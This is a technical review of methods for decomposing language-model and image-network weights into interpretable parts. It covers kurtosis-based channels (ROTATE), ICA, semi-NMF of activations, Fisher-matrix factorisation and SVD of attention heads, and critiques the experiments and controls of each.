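Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether high kurtosis also marks neurons with a single concept. They compared random neurons with "concept vectors", neurons that other researchers had matched to single concepts. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. This test is partly circular, because concept vectors are known for their clear vocabulary projections. But removing concept vectors makes the model worse at generating knowledge about their concepts, which is separate evidence that they matter.

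Over 4 trillion tokens of training, the median kurtosis for OLMo-2-7B's output weights started near zero, rose sharply early on and then levelled off. It was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Training therefore produces the heavy tails, but some of the rise could come from the token vectors, because the unembedding matrix also starts out random and changes during training. Projecting random vectors through the trained unembedding would show how much.

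Kurtosis measures how few tokens a vector affects, not whether those tokens are related. Suppose a neuron in a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary raises 50 tokens about riding equally and leaves the rest at zero, giving an excess kurtosis of about 5,100. If it also raises 50 tokens about parents by the same amount, the value falls to about 2,550, the same as for a neuron that raises 100 tokens about riding. Mixing independent sources lowers kurtosis, as shown earlier, but a neuron with two concepts can still have much higher kurtosis than a typical neuron.

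The interpretation of kurtosis also depends on what it is taken over. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* links heavy-tailed activations across inputs to neurons that respond to a single feature. By contrast, *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2025) measures how entangled a neuron is by the distance between its output distribution and a Gaussian. ROTATE does not use activations, so it depends on neither interpretation.

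### How ROTATE finds a channel

ROTATE searches for a vector v with the same length as w that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

The first term rewards high kurtosis across the vocabulary. The rest is one minus the cosine between v and w, which penalises moving away from the neuron. Instead of adjusting v directly, ROTATE learns a vector h and reflects w in the plane perpendicular to it:

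v = wR, where R = I − 2hhᵀ / ‖h‖²

A reflection preserves length, so the optimisation can't improve its objective by making v longer. Although the method's name suggests a rotation, one reflection is enough, because setting h = w − v takes w to any chosen v of the same length. Avrahamy and colleagues also tried two reflections, which together make a rotation, and got almost identical results.

The full procedure is:

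1. Start from a random h. In a space with thousands of dimensions, h is nearly perpendicular to w, so v starts very close to w.
2. Adjust h by gradient descent for up to 3,000 steps. The final v is a channel.
3. Mask the tokens whose scores on this channel are more than k standard deviations from the mean, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis.
4. Return to the original w and repeat with a new h, for 50 channels in the main experiments.

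Masking is essential for finding different directions. When Avrahamy and colleagues ran the search 20 times on the same neurons without masking, nearly every run found the same direction. They also tried subtracting each channel from w before the next search, which is closer to how ICA removes components, but the channels then reconstructed w less well.

The search must mask "glitch tokens" from the start. These tokens rarely appeared in training and have vectors of extreme length, so the search otherwise tends to settle on them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* avoids this problem by taking the kurtosis of cosines, which do not depend on vector length.

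Of the settings that Avrahamy and colleagues tried, λ = 0.3 and k = 4 gave the best balance between reconstructing w and keeping the channels distinct. With λ = 0.3, a vector at right angles to w can have a lower loss than w if its value of 1 + Kurt is at least 28 times that of w. Channels can therefore end up far from w. In the runs without masking on layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the direction that recurred had a mean cosine of 0.42 with w, an angle of about 65 degrees.

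One example is neuron 9005 in the same layer. It is a gated neuron, so the sign of its activation depends mainly on its "up" weights. A gate channel for "until" matches text such as "it wasn't until 1817", and an "up" channel for the same word makes the activation negative. The output weights have channels for "wasn't", "until" and "wait", and a negative activation promotes the tokens in these channels. When the activation is positive, usually in text about negation or minus signs, the neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" instead.

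### Why this is not ICA

ROTATE and FastICA both search for non-Gaussian directions one at a time, and both can use kurtosis to recognise them. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, the key difference is that ICA needs many observations, while ROTATE works on a single weight vector.

The scores vU are the projections of all the token vectors onto v, so maximising their kurtosis without the penalty would search for non-Gaussian directions in the unembedding matrix. This is close to running ICA on that matrix with tokens as the samples, and it would give the same directions for every neuron in the model. The neuron affects the result only through the starting point and the penalty for moving away from w.

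ICA requires uncorrelated sources, and under that requirement Comon's theorem gives the conditions for them to be unique. ROTATE does no whitening and lets its channels overlap, which suits related concepts better, but it has no model of how channels combine into a neuron and no comparable guarantee. Its channels still have the advantage of not depending on arbitrary coordinates, because rotating the residual stream changes w and U together and leaves the loss the same.

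ROTATE gives similar results across repeated runs. Avrahamy and colleagues ran it from four random starts on 50 gate vectors in Gemma and paired the channels from different runs. Matched channels had a mean cosine of 0.9, and their lists of top tokens had a mean Jaccard similarity (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either list) of 0.8. The search therefore finds stable solutions to its loss, although a random weight vector might have stable solutions too.

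### Do channels predict what activates a neuron?

The main tests covered 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each gate channel, a language model wrote a description from the channel's top 50 tokens and from passages that strongly activated it. The descriptions therefore depended on text, although the channels were found without it.

The faithfulness test checks whether the neuron responds to the concept in a channel's description. A language model wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 unrelated ones, and the channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. The completeness test starts from passages that strongly activate the neuron. For each passage, Avrahamy and colleagues took the channel best aligned with the neuron's input, and a judge model had to pick that channel's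 description from a set that also included four descriptions from other neurons.

The comparison between ROTATE and SAE features uses the 15 SAE features most aligned with each neuron's weights. The table gives results for the better of two ways of describing those features.

| Score | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
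| Faithfulness, SAE features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Completeness, SAE features | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE did best in every column. Its faithfulness scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for SAE features across both ways of describing them. But more than half of the channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The random baseline also passed 17–25% of the time, well above the 5% expected by chance at the significance threshold, so the matching sentences probably activate neurons more in general.

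The completeness scores are harder to interpret because ROTATE picks the best-aligned of 50 channels for each passage. The description of that channel is likely to suit the passage better than four descriptions chosen at random, so even 50 channels from an unrelated neuron might beat the 20% expected by chance. The SAE comparison also picks the best-aligned feature, but from only 15, which gives ROTATE an advantage. A fairer control would take the best-aligned of 50 channels from a different neuron.

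Completeness was also higher in the main layers than in the layers added in a wider sweep, where it fell to between 36% and 44% across both models. Faithfulness in the added layers stayed between 43% and 50%.

Avrahamy and colleagues then combined the channel descriptions into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with descriptions from two established methods on 150 Llama neurons. A judge model decided which description better explained an activating passage. ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons against the stronger method based only on activations on moderately activating passages from the Pile, a large text collection. On the most strongly activating Pile passages, it nearly tied with the other method, which combines activating text with the raw vocabulary projection.

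The judge's instructions may have helped ROTATE. They told the judge to prefer a description if at least one of its themes fitted and not to penalise the others, which favours the long lists that ROTATE tends to produce. One ROTATE description covered workplace interactions, code overrides, logins, compass directions and possibly female names. ROTATE can also miss the obvious theme. For a Llama neuron that fired on "poem", it listed code snippets, word fragments and coupons, while the activation-based description correctly mentioned poetic forms.

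### The FastICA and top-token baselines

For the FastICA baseline, Avrahamy and colleagues used kurtosis as the contrast function and took the token embeddings with the highest and lowest similarity to a neuron's weights. They tested 20 neurons each from layers 4 and 18 of Gemma and described the components the same way as ROTATE's channels. FastICA scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness.

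The paper describes FastICA's scores as at or below chance. The random baseline for the same two layers scored 0.17 and 0.24 for faithfulness and 0.20 for completeness, so FastICA was slightly above it on faithfulness and slightly below it on completeness. With 40 neurons, neither difference is good evidence that FastICA differs from chance. The gap between FastICA and ROTATE, which scored 0.46–0.47 and 0.55–0.60 on these layers, is much clearer.

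This result is little evidence about ICA on a whole weight matrix, which would treat neurons as the samples. The samples here were tokens, and the neuron's weights only determined which tokens to include. FastICA could describe differences among those tokens, but its components did not have to add up to the neuron's weights or even stay close to them.

Choosing tokens from both extremes also splits them into two separate groups along w. A two-group distribution has strongly negative kurtosis, so FastICA can return this artefact of the selection as a source. Avrahamy and colleagues do not give the number of embeddings in each run, so it's unclear how vulnerable the components were to spurious spikes. A direct test would be to run ICA on all of a layer's weights, with random matrices of the same shape as a control, and put the components through the same behavioural tests.

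The other baseline repeatedly took the 50 highest-scoring tokens in the neuron's raw projection, treated them as a channel and masked them. On 20 neurons it scored 0.10 for faithfulness and 4% for completeness. A judge with no useful information should get about 20% for completeness, so the descriptions must have been misleading, perhaps because lists of unrelated tokens made them vague. The result shows that splitting up the raw token ranking doesn't work, but it is too odd to use as a measure of how much ROTATE's optimisation adds.

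### Removing channels from a neuron

Ablation can test whether a channel is responsible for part of a neuron's behaviour. If v has unit length, removing it changes the weights to

w_ablated = w − (w·v)v

For each gate vector, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 1,000 inputs that activated the neuron most and assigned each to the channel best aligned with it. Removing an input's assigned channel pushed the neuron's activation on that input towards zero, while removing a channel assigned to other inputs left it almost unchanged.

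Part of this difference is guaranteed by how inputs are assigned to channels. For an input x, ablating channel v lowers w·x by exactly (w·v)(v·x), and x is assigned to its best-aligned channel, the v with the largest v·x. The reduction will therefore tend to be largest for the assigned channel, even if the channels don't correspond to meaningful concepts.

A simple model gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the neuron's 50 channels all have a cosine of 0.42 with w and are otherwise unrelated, and the inputs are Gaussian. For the top 1,000 of 2 million inputs, removing the assigned channel would leave about 58% of w·x, and removing another channel would leave about 83%. The reported values are much closer to 0% and 100%, so the assignment alone probably doesn't explain them. But real inputs are not Gaussian and cluster around particular words, which could widen the gap even for arbitrary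 directions. Repeating the ablation with random directions at the same angle to w would show whether it does.

Output weights need a different test, because all their channels act together whenever the neuron fires. Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes, a technique that replaces a token's vector in a prompt with the vector being studied and infers its meaning from what the model generates. They inserted the neuron's output vector with and without a channel and counted how often the channel's top 50 tokens appeared. Removing the channel reduced their frequency by 87–90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it by 14–24% on average, with standard deviations of 55–60 percentage points.

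The reduction is large, and in this test, unlike the gate ablation, the model generates text. However, the result is again partly expected, because the test removes a direction and then counts the tokens most aligned with it. The test also scaled the inserted vector up by as much as 400 times to match the length of a token embedding, so the model processed it as an input word. In normal use, the neuron adds a much smaller vector to a residual stream that already contains much other information. Neither ablation measured how the model's ordinary predictions change when a neuron loses one channel.

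### Are the channels really in the neuron?

If a method finds meaningful directions near any vector, even a random one, finding them near a neuron is not evidence that training put them there. Avrahamy and colleagues did not report running ROTATE on random vectors, but there is reason to expect it would find channels in them.

If Gemma's 256,000 token vectors had equal length and random directions in its 2,304-dimensional stream, and w were also random, turning w about 53 degrees towards a single token would raise the excess kurtosis from zero to about 8. With λ = 0.3, this gain would outweigh the penalty for moving. After masking, the search could do the same with another token. In a trained model, related tokens have similar vectors, so a channel that turned towards "ride" would probably also include "Ride" and "riding". The channel would look like a concept, but that concept would come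 almost entirely from the unembedding matrix rather than the random vector.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't rule this out. After 50 channels, the combined vector had a cosine above 0.95 with w. But adding 20 channels that each have a cosine of 0.42 with w and are otherwise unrelated gives a cosine of 0.90, because their shared parts add up while the rest mostly averages out. Avrahamy and colleagues got 0.88 with 20 masked channels. Good reconstruction is therefore nearly automatic here, as are the close fits of semi-NMF.

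A channel's top tokens may also not stand out in the neuron's original projection. At a cosine of 0.42 with w, as in the runs without masking, about 82% of a channel's squared length is perpendicular to w. Its highest token scores could therefore come mainly from a part that the neuron's own vector doesn't contain.

This would be a bigger problem for output weights than for input weights. A neuron always writes the same output vector, scaled by its activation, so its direct effect on a token depends only on the original projection. If a channel promotes a token but the full vector doesn't, the rest of the vector has cancelled that promotion, and the channel can matter only if a later layer responds to its direction separately. Input weights don't have this limitation. A passage may align with one channel but not the others, so a concept can make the neuron fire even if it doesn't show up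 in the overall token ranking.

The strongest evidence against these doubts is behavioural, especially the faithfulness test, which checks whether the neuron itself responds to new sentences. ROTATE's channels passed this test about two to three times as often as the random baseline, and more often than SAE features chosen for their similarity to the same weights. Many of the channels therefore do describe text that activates the neuron.

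But a random vector might also pass this test. Anything that aligns strongly with a channel also tends to align with the vector the channel was built around, so descriptions of a random vector's channels could predict its dot products with new text. The test shows that a channel is a useful description of what a neuron responds to, but not that the model learned the channel as a separate unit. To show that, ROTATE would need to do better on real neurons than on random vectors put through the same steps.

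### Concepts without tokens

ROTATE can only find concepts that correspond to a small set of tokens in the vocabulary. A neuron that tracks position in the text or a relation between two phrases may have no such set. Even a neuron with a clear effect on the vocabulary can lack high kurtosis if it affects most tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a "partition" neuron of this kind, which promotes tokens that begin with a space and suppresses the others.

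The same study describes entropy neurons, whose large output weights are mostly perpendicular to the unembedding vectors. Activating one makes the final normalisation shrink the token scores, so the model becomes less confident while the ranking of the correct token stays mostly the same. Vocabulary projection can't reveal this function, because the neuron acts through the normalisation step. ROTATE would still search for 50 channels in the neuron's weights and might return groups of related tokens that have little to do with its function.

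In earlier layers, the residual stream may also be poorly aligned with the unembedding matrix, so Avrahamy and colleagues chose middle and late layers of Llama. They considered Gemma's early layers suitable because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its first layers receive vectors that still resemble those used to score tokens. In Llama, where the two matrices differ, completeness was 41% in layer 4 and 36% in layer 8.

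## Non-negative factors of convolution weights, neuron activations and gradients

No published interpretability study appears to have run NMF directly on a transformer's weights. *B08 — ICA / NMF* proposes factorising OV matrices to check circuits, the groups of components that researchers link to a behaviour by experiment. If the factors matched a circuit, the circuit would be less likely to be an artefact of the method that found it. *Greenformers* (2021) covers NMF as a way to make transformers smaller and faster, but compression needs only a close approximation of the weights, so the factors need not be meaningful. The nearest evidence comes from the weights of image networks, followed by the activations of transformer neurons and the gradients of a transformer's predictions.

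### Convolution weights in image networks

In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from a small window of the previous layer's output, such as 3 × 3 positions, and the network applies the same neuron across the whole image. One neuron's activations across the image form a channel. Each neuron therefore has one input weight for every combination of window position and input channel.

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, simplify these weights with "one-sided NMF". The weights of one neuron can form a matrix V with a row for each window position and a column for each input channel. One-sided NMF approximates it as

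V ≈ SC, with C ≥ 0

The entries of S can be positive or negative, so this is semi-NMF. Each row of C represents a group of input channels, and the matching column of S maps where in the window that group excites or inhibits the neuron. With three factors, the maps can be shown as the red, green and blue of a small picture. Such pictures showed horizontal bands in the weights of some networks' last layers. *Weight Banding* links the bands to global average pooling, a final step that averages each channel over the whole image.

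The most detailed example is in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021). One layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 has 15 neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth texture on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. The researchers saw in the detectors' weights that the strongest input neurons fell into the same two clusters each time. To check this, they ran one-sided NMF on the weights connecting six of the detectors to earlier layers, and got one factor for high frequencies (fine detail) and one for low frequencies.

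Images optimised to activate one factor showed generic fine texture, while those optimised for the other showed smooth texture. On artificial patterns, both factors responded to frequency but responded little to orientation. NMF also found similar pairs of factors in three other image networks. These tests show what the factors respond to, but the researchers did not remove either factor to see whether the detectors stopped working.

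The two spatial maps were close to exact opposites: where one factor excites a detector, the other inhibits it. If they were exact opposites, the weights would be

shᵀ − slᵀ = s(h − l)ᵀ

where s is the spatial map, and h and l are the high- and low-frequency groups. SVD would then return a single part that contrasts the two groups. One-sided NMF needs two factors because a group can't contain negative entries. Splitting one component into two was a drawback in the earlier example of semi-NMF, but here it helps, since a researcher can test each group of neurons separately. It also means that NMF did little more than sort the input neurons by the sign of their weights.

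InceptionV1's design may also have helped. It has a narrow layer between the two layers, so the weights that connect them are already a product of two smaller matrices. But the other networks had no such layer and still gave similar factors.

Voss and colleagues describe cases where factoring works less well. Boundary detectors, one layer later, respond to a change from fine to smooth texture in either direction. NMF puts the detectors for both directions into one factor because they affect the boundary detector in the same way. A factor therefore groups inputs by their effect on a neuron, and those inputs may have different meanings. Multiplying the weights of successive layers, to see how a boundary detector depends on neurons two layers back, can hide a connection. Fine detail excites the boundary detector by one route and inhibits it by another, so the two effects cancel in the product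 and the connection seems to disappear. Voss and colleagues also point out that factors no longer line up with the network's nonlinear functions, and that factoring each neuron separately makes it hard to combine the results into a picture of the whole model.

The closest equivalent in a transformer would be the input weights of one MLP multiplied by the output weights of an earlier one. In GPT-2 Small this gives a 3,072 × 3,072 neuron-to-neuron matrix. Rotating the residual stream leaves this matrix unchanged, and GPT-2's neuron activations never fall below about −0.17, so non-negative groups of earlier neurons would make sense. But the product leaves out the layers in between, and routes that cancel each other could disappear from it in the same way.

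### Groups of MLP neurons from activations

Ordinary NMF applies to the chess program AlphaZero, which is not a transformer, because its activations are non-negative. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used 36 factors for each block, 720 in total, and left most of the factors in later layers unexplained. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) factored the hidden states of the language model BERT into directions whose entries can have any sign, with non-negative coefficients, and interpreted each direction from the words that activated it most.

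In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva used semi-NMF to factor a matrix A of MLP activations as A ≈ ZY, where the columns of Z are neuron groups and Y contains their non-negative strengths on each token. To keep the groups small, the method keeps only the largest entries in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero. Multiplying a group z by the MLP's output weights gives W_out z, a combination of the columns of W_out and the direction that the group writes to the residual stream. The group has no single input direction, because each neuron applies its nonlinearity before the group combines their activations.

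Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 factors per layer in several layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the detection test, a language model described each factor from the passages where the factor was most active. The researchers then generated five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones, and compared how closely the neurons' activations aligned with the factor in each set. For more than 75% of factors, the alignment was closer in the matching sentences. This is a fairly weak test, since a factor unrelated to its description might pass about half the time.

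Semi-NMF roughly matched or outperformed public SAEs on this test, and outperformed SAEs of the same size trained on the same activations. The comparison with public SAEs is less direct because their descriptions came from an existing online collection rather than the same procedure.

The steering test checks whether a factor affects what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma the prompt "I think that" and amplified one factor at a time, at seven strengths in both directions. A judge model scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the factor's concept, and they used the score from the best setting. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a chosen concept.

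However, taking the better of the two directions makes the test easier to pass. Y has no negative entries, so a factor only adds its direction in the model's normal activity, but its score could come from the opposite direction. In later layers, the descriptions also came from the tokens that a factor's output direction promotes or suppresses most, so any method should have some success at steering towards them. Both points apply to the other methods too, so they affect the scores more than the ranking.

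The study also can't show that non-negativity was responsible for the success, because it left out PCA and ICA on the grounds that earlier work had found them worse than SAEs. As shown earlier, adding one factor is enough to make the strengths in any factorisation non-negative. That factor is minus the sum of the others, so it would usually involve many neurons. The limit on group size rules out such a factor, and may therefore matter more than non-negativity.

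### Neurons shared between weekdays

The neuron groups overlap, and the overlap reveals more about how an MLP works. Shafran and colleagues factored activations on text about units of time, then repeatedly factored the resulting neuron groups into fewer factors. In GPT-2 Small, factors for single days merged into factors for parts of the week, then into one for days in general.

The seven weekday factors shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. The researchers amplified these neurons in GPT-2 Large after the prompt "I think that" and measured how the score of each weekday's token changed. Amplifying the core raised all seven scores by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. For example, amplifying Tuesday's neurons raised the score of "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but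 lowered every other day's score by at least 2.2.

This is good evidence that the groups do different jobs, because the researchers chose the neurons from their activations and then measured an effect on the output. The evidence covers only one family of concepts, which has obvious tokens to measure. It also shows that groups with non-negative strengths can still have effects that cancel, because the core promotes all the days while the exclusive neurons mostly work by suppressing the wrong ones.

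Barez and colleagues note that large-scale comparisons between semi-NMF and SAEs are still limited. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 factors, while public SAEs often have tens of thousands. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, rates semi-NMF as effective at separating concepts but unstable between runs.

### Gradients and sensitivity to the weights

Matena and Raffel, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, get closer to the weights by measuring how much each prediction depends on them. Their method, NPEFF, starts from a Fisher matrix for each input x:

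F(x) = E[ggᵀ]

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of a possible output with respect to the model's parameters, and E averages over the outputs, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. A small change δ to the parameters changes the model's predictions for x by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, measured by the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

NPEFF then approximates the Fisher matrix of every example i with a shared set of components:

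F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Each hⱼ is a direction in parameter space, with entries of any sign, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of component j in example i. Substituting this into the previous formula gives the predicted change as

½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (hⱼ·δ)²

No term can be negative, so one component's sensitivity can't cancel another's. If δ points along h₁ and is at right angles to the other directions, only examples with a large wᵢ₁ should change much.

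Matena and Raffel mainly used SmolLM2, a transformer with 360 million parameters, for which a full Fisher matrix would have about 130 quadrillion entries. They instead stored each matrix as a few gradient-like vectors and compressed each vector to at most 16,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors. They applied the method to film-review sentiment, question topics, customer requests and trivia, with 512 or 2,048 components per task.

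Many components had a recognisable theme, such as questions about losing weight quickly or about the year someone died. Human judges saw a definite or possible theme in 78% of the components for question topics and 90% of those for trivia, but in at most 3% of random groups of examples.

To test whether the components affect the model's behaviour, Matena and Raffel reconstructed the parameter directions from their compressed versions, assuming that most entries of each direction are near zero. They removed some of the overlap with other components, moved the model's parameters along one direction and measured how much the predictions changed. The table shows the change on a component's 16 strongest examples divided by the change on random examples, averaged over components. G-NPEFF is a version that needs less compute and uses only the gradient for the model's top prediction.

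| Method | Film reviews | Question topics | Customer requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Clusters of gradients | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The strongest examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices than average, so they were not simply more fragile. However, some selectivity is built in, since NPEFF chooses directions to match the sensitivity of these same examples. The comparison with SVD is more informative because G-NPEFF and SVD start from the same gradients, yet G-NPEFF's changes were 3 to 13 times as selective. Non-negative strengths may be part of the reason, but it could matter just as much that G-NPEFF's directions don't have to be at right angles to each other.

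Comparing against random examples is also an easy test, because a change that disrupts questions about losing weight quickly might disrupt all questions about diet just as much. Testing the change on closely related examples would show how specific the component is. Matena and Raffel acknowledge that the experiment finds directions that matter for certain examples but doesn't prove that the model runs a particular algorithm on them.

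The components can also contain information that the model fails to use. SmolLM2 classified 63.8% of film reviews correctly without examples in its prompt, and 91.6% with six well-chosen ones. Matena and Raffel built a simple classifier from the components of the model prompted without examples, using the true labels only to decide which components counted as positive or negative. The classifier was right on 88.7% of reviews and agreed with the six-example model on 89%. The examples may therefore mostly change how the model uses abilities it already has.

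### Why strengths suit non-negativity better than weights

In each of these methods, only one side of the factorisation has to be non-negative:

| What the researchers factored | Non-negative side | Side with any signs |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution weights | Input channels in each group | Where the group excites or inhibits |
| MLP activations | Strength of each neuron group on each token | Neurons in each group |
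| Fisher matrices, built from gradients | Strength of each component in each example | Direction in parameter space |

For activations, the non-negative factor measures how strongly a concept is present in a token. For Fisher matrices, it measures how strongly a change to the weights affects a prediction. Both have a natural minimum of zero. Weights have no such minimum, because a negative weight is a connection with its own effect. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* notes that about half the weights in a typical network are negative, and argues that they have a different role from positive ones because ReLU treats the two differently.

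These results also depend much less on arbitrary coordinates than those from NMF of raw weights. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change any neuron's activation, so the neuron groups stay the same. It rotates the gradients but preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so NPEFF finds the same strengths, apart from small errors from the random projection. Rescaling paired weights is still a problem for NPEFF, as Kim showed it is for other uses of gradients.

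Another option is to apply non-negativity to shares of a weight instead of the weight itself. Bağcı and colleagues do this to split neurons in image models, including the vision transformer DINOv2, into several subunits each. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and cluster them by which earlier units contributed. If an earlier unit matters mainly to some clusters, the subunits for those clusters share its weight equally; otherwise all the subunits share it equally. Every share is non-negative and the shares of each weight add up to one, so each weight keeps its sign and the subunits together reproduce the neuron exactly. The images that activate each subunit tend to be more alike than those that activate the whole neuron, which is evidence for the split. The exact reproduction is not, because any shares that add up to one would give it. The method also needs a dataset to choose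 the shares, so it doesn't show that the weights alone determine the subunits.

Neither semi-NMF of activations nor NPEFF divides a weight matrix into parts. With 100 neuron groups, semi-NMF's output directions span at most 100 of the 768 dimensions that an MLP in GPT-2 Small can write to, and they depend on the text used to find them. NPEFF's directions describe changes to the weights, and they don't sum to the weights themselves.

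Even a perfect factorisation of one matrix wouldn't determine the model's overall behaviour. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that inspecting any single weight matrix isn't always enough to distinguish two transformers that compute different functions. The proof relies on specially constructed weights, including layers that pass their input on almost unchanged, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained models.

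The core weekday neurons together raise the score of every weekday, so their columns in the output weights may share a direction. If so, factorising those weights might group the same neurons without using any text. Comparing groups found in the weights with groups found in the activations of the same layer would test more directly how much of this structure is visible in the weights alone, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

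## Singular vectors and trained parameter decompositions compared

NMF and ICA are only worth running on transformer weights if they find structure that other methods miss. SVD is the obvious baseline because it needs no data or random initialisation, and researchers have tested it on transformers far more than NMF or ICA. Newer methods select components by their effect on the model's computation, which usually requires data and often a long training run.

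### Singular vectors inside attention heads

Each component of an SVD reads one direction of the residual stream and writes another. Manvi and Tajreen (2026) note in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* that by 2022 researchers had found that the singular vectors of attention and MLP matrices often line up with groups of related tokens. Interpreting a component from these tokens is ambiguous, because reversing the signs of both directions leaves the component unchanged. The tokens that a write direction promotes and the tokens it suppresses are therefore equally valid descriptions of its meaning. Finding a group of related tokens also doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

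In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested whether single parts carry signals between heads. They mainly studied GPT-2 Small on prompts in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier experiments had traced this ability to particular heads. "Duplicate token" heads respond to the repeated name and pass a signal to "inhibition" heads, which make a "mover" head attend less to that name, so it copies the other name.

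Elhage and colleagues had proposed a score for how much an earlier matrix W₁ communicates with a later matrix W₂:

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries, and stream vectors are rows. The score was too noisy to use for whole heads, because pairs of heads that interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues instead scored each of a head's 64 singular parts separately. A part's singular value appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the score depends only on the direction the part writes. In one inhibition head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average, whereas the largest of 64 Gaussian numbers is usually only about 2.4 above. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern, and the duplicate token head relied on two parts.

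Merullo and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring part from each inhibition head in turn. This generally reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%, although one of the four heads showed little effect. The reduction is substantial given that each test removed only one of 64 parts from one of several heads that do the same job. Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one write direction made the mover head avoid either the first name or the second, depending on the multiple. Random heads and other parts had no such effect. These results are causal evidence that the part carries a position in the list rather than a name.

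However, the researchers already knew from experiments on the running model which heads to examine. They also found no such channel for signals that affect a later head's keys.

*Beyond Components* looks for several functions within one head. The researchers gave every singular part in GPT-2 Small a mask between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many parts as possible. On the task with two names, the masks removed 91% of the parts and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they removed 97% and accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. On a task about numbers, they removed 95%, but the exact-match score was only 33%.

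One attention head in layer 9 had parts with apparently different roles. One part gave names an average score of +3.5 and actions −4.4, another responded most to names, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. These roles were inferred from scores on example prompts, not from removing each part. The masks did better than keeping the parts with the largest singular values, so the size of a part's singular value is a poor guide to its importance. But because the masks are trained on the task, they might also work with directions other than singular vectors, so the results are better evidence that each task needs few dimensions than that SVD found the right ones.

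### Why singular vectors might match features

Nothing in the definition of SVD refers to features, so any match needs an explanation. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer one based on how a QK matrix learns. They added an attention head to the small superposition model of Elhage and colleagues and trained it to attend whenever feature x₁ was in the query and feature y₁ was in the key. They proved that, under their assumptions, the trained QK matrix has a single part, with directions proportional to

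Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁

where Σ_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all the features that can appear in the query, and Σ_Y is the same for the key. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, both matrices are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors match the features exactly. Otherwise, the singular vector is the direction that detects the feature, which can differ from the feature's own direction. ICA makes the same distinction between measuring a source and writing it.

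Several features can match singular vectors only if they are nearly orthogonal. In the small model, which had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs for the head to detect, training made the features in those pairs nearly orthogonal, and all of them aligned with singular vectors. The pairs' assigned strengths fell in equal steps from 26 to 7. If the strengths had been equal, orthogonal features would have produced equal singular values, and SVD could have returned any mixture of the features.

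No one knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence instead. A head's attention score for query vector r and key vector s is a sum over its singular parts:

σ₁(r·u₁)(v₁·s) + σ₂(r·u₂)(v₂·s) + …

If the parts match features, only a few terms should be large. In Pythia-160M, a small language model with saved copies from throughout its training, the terms became more concentrated during training. By the end, one to four parts were typically enough to account for a head's extra attention to a token on the two-name task. The largest terms often came from parts with the smallest singular values, so keeping only the parts with the largest singular values could discard the ones that contribute most to this attention.

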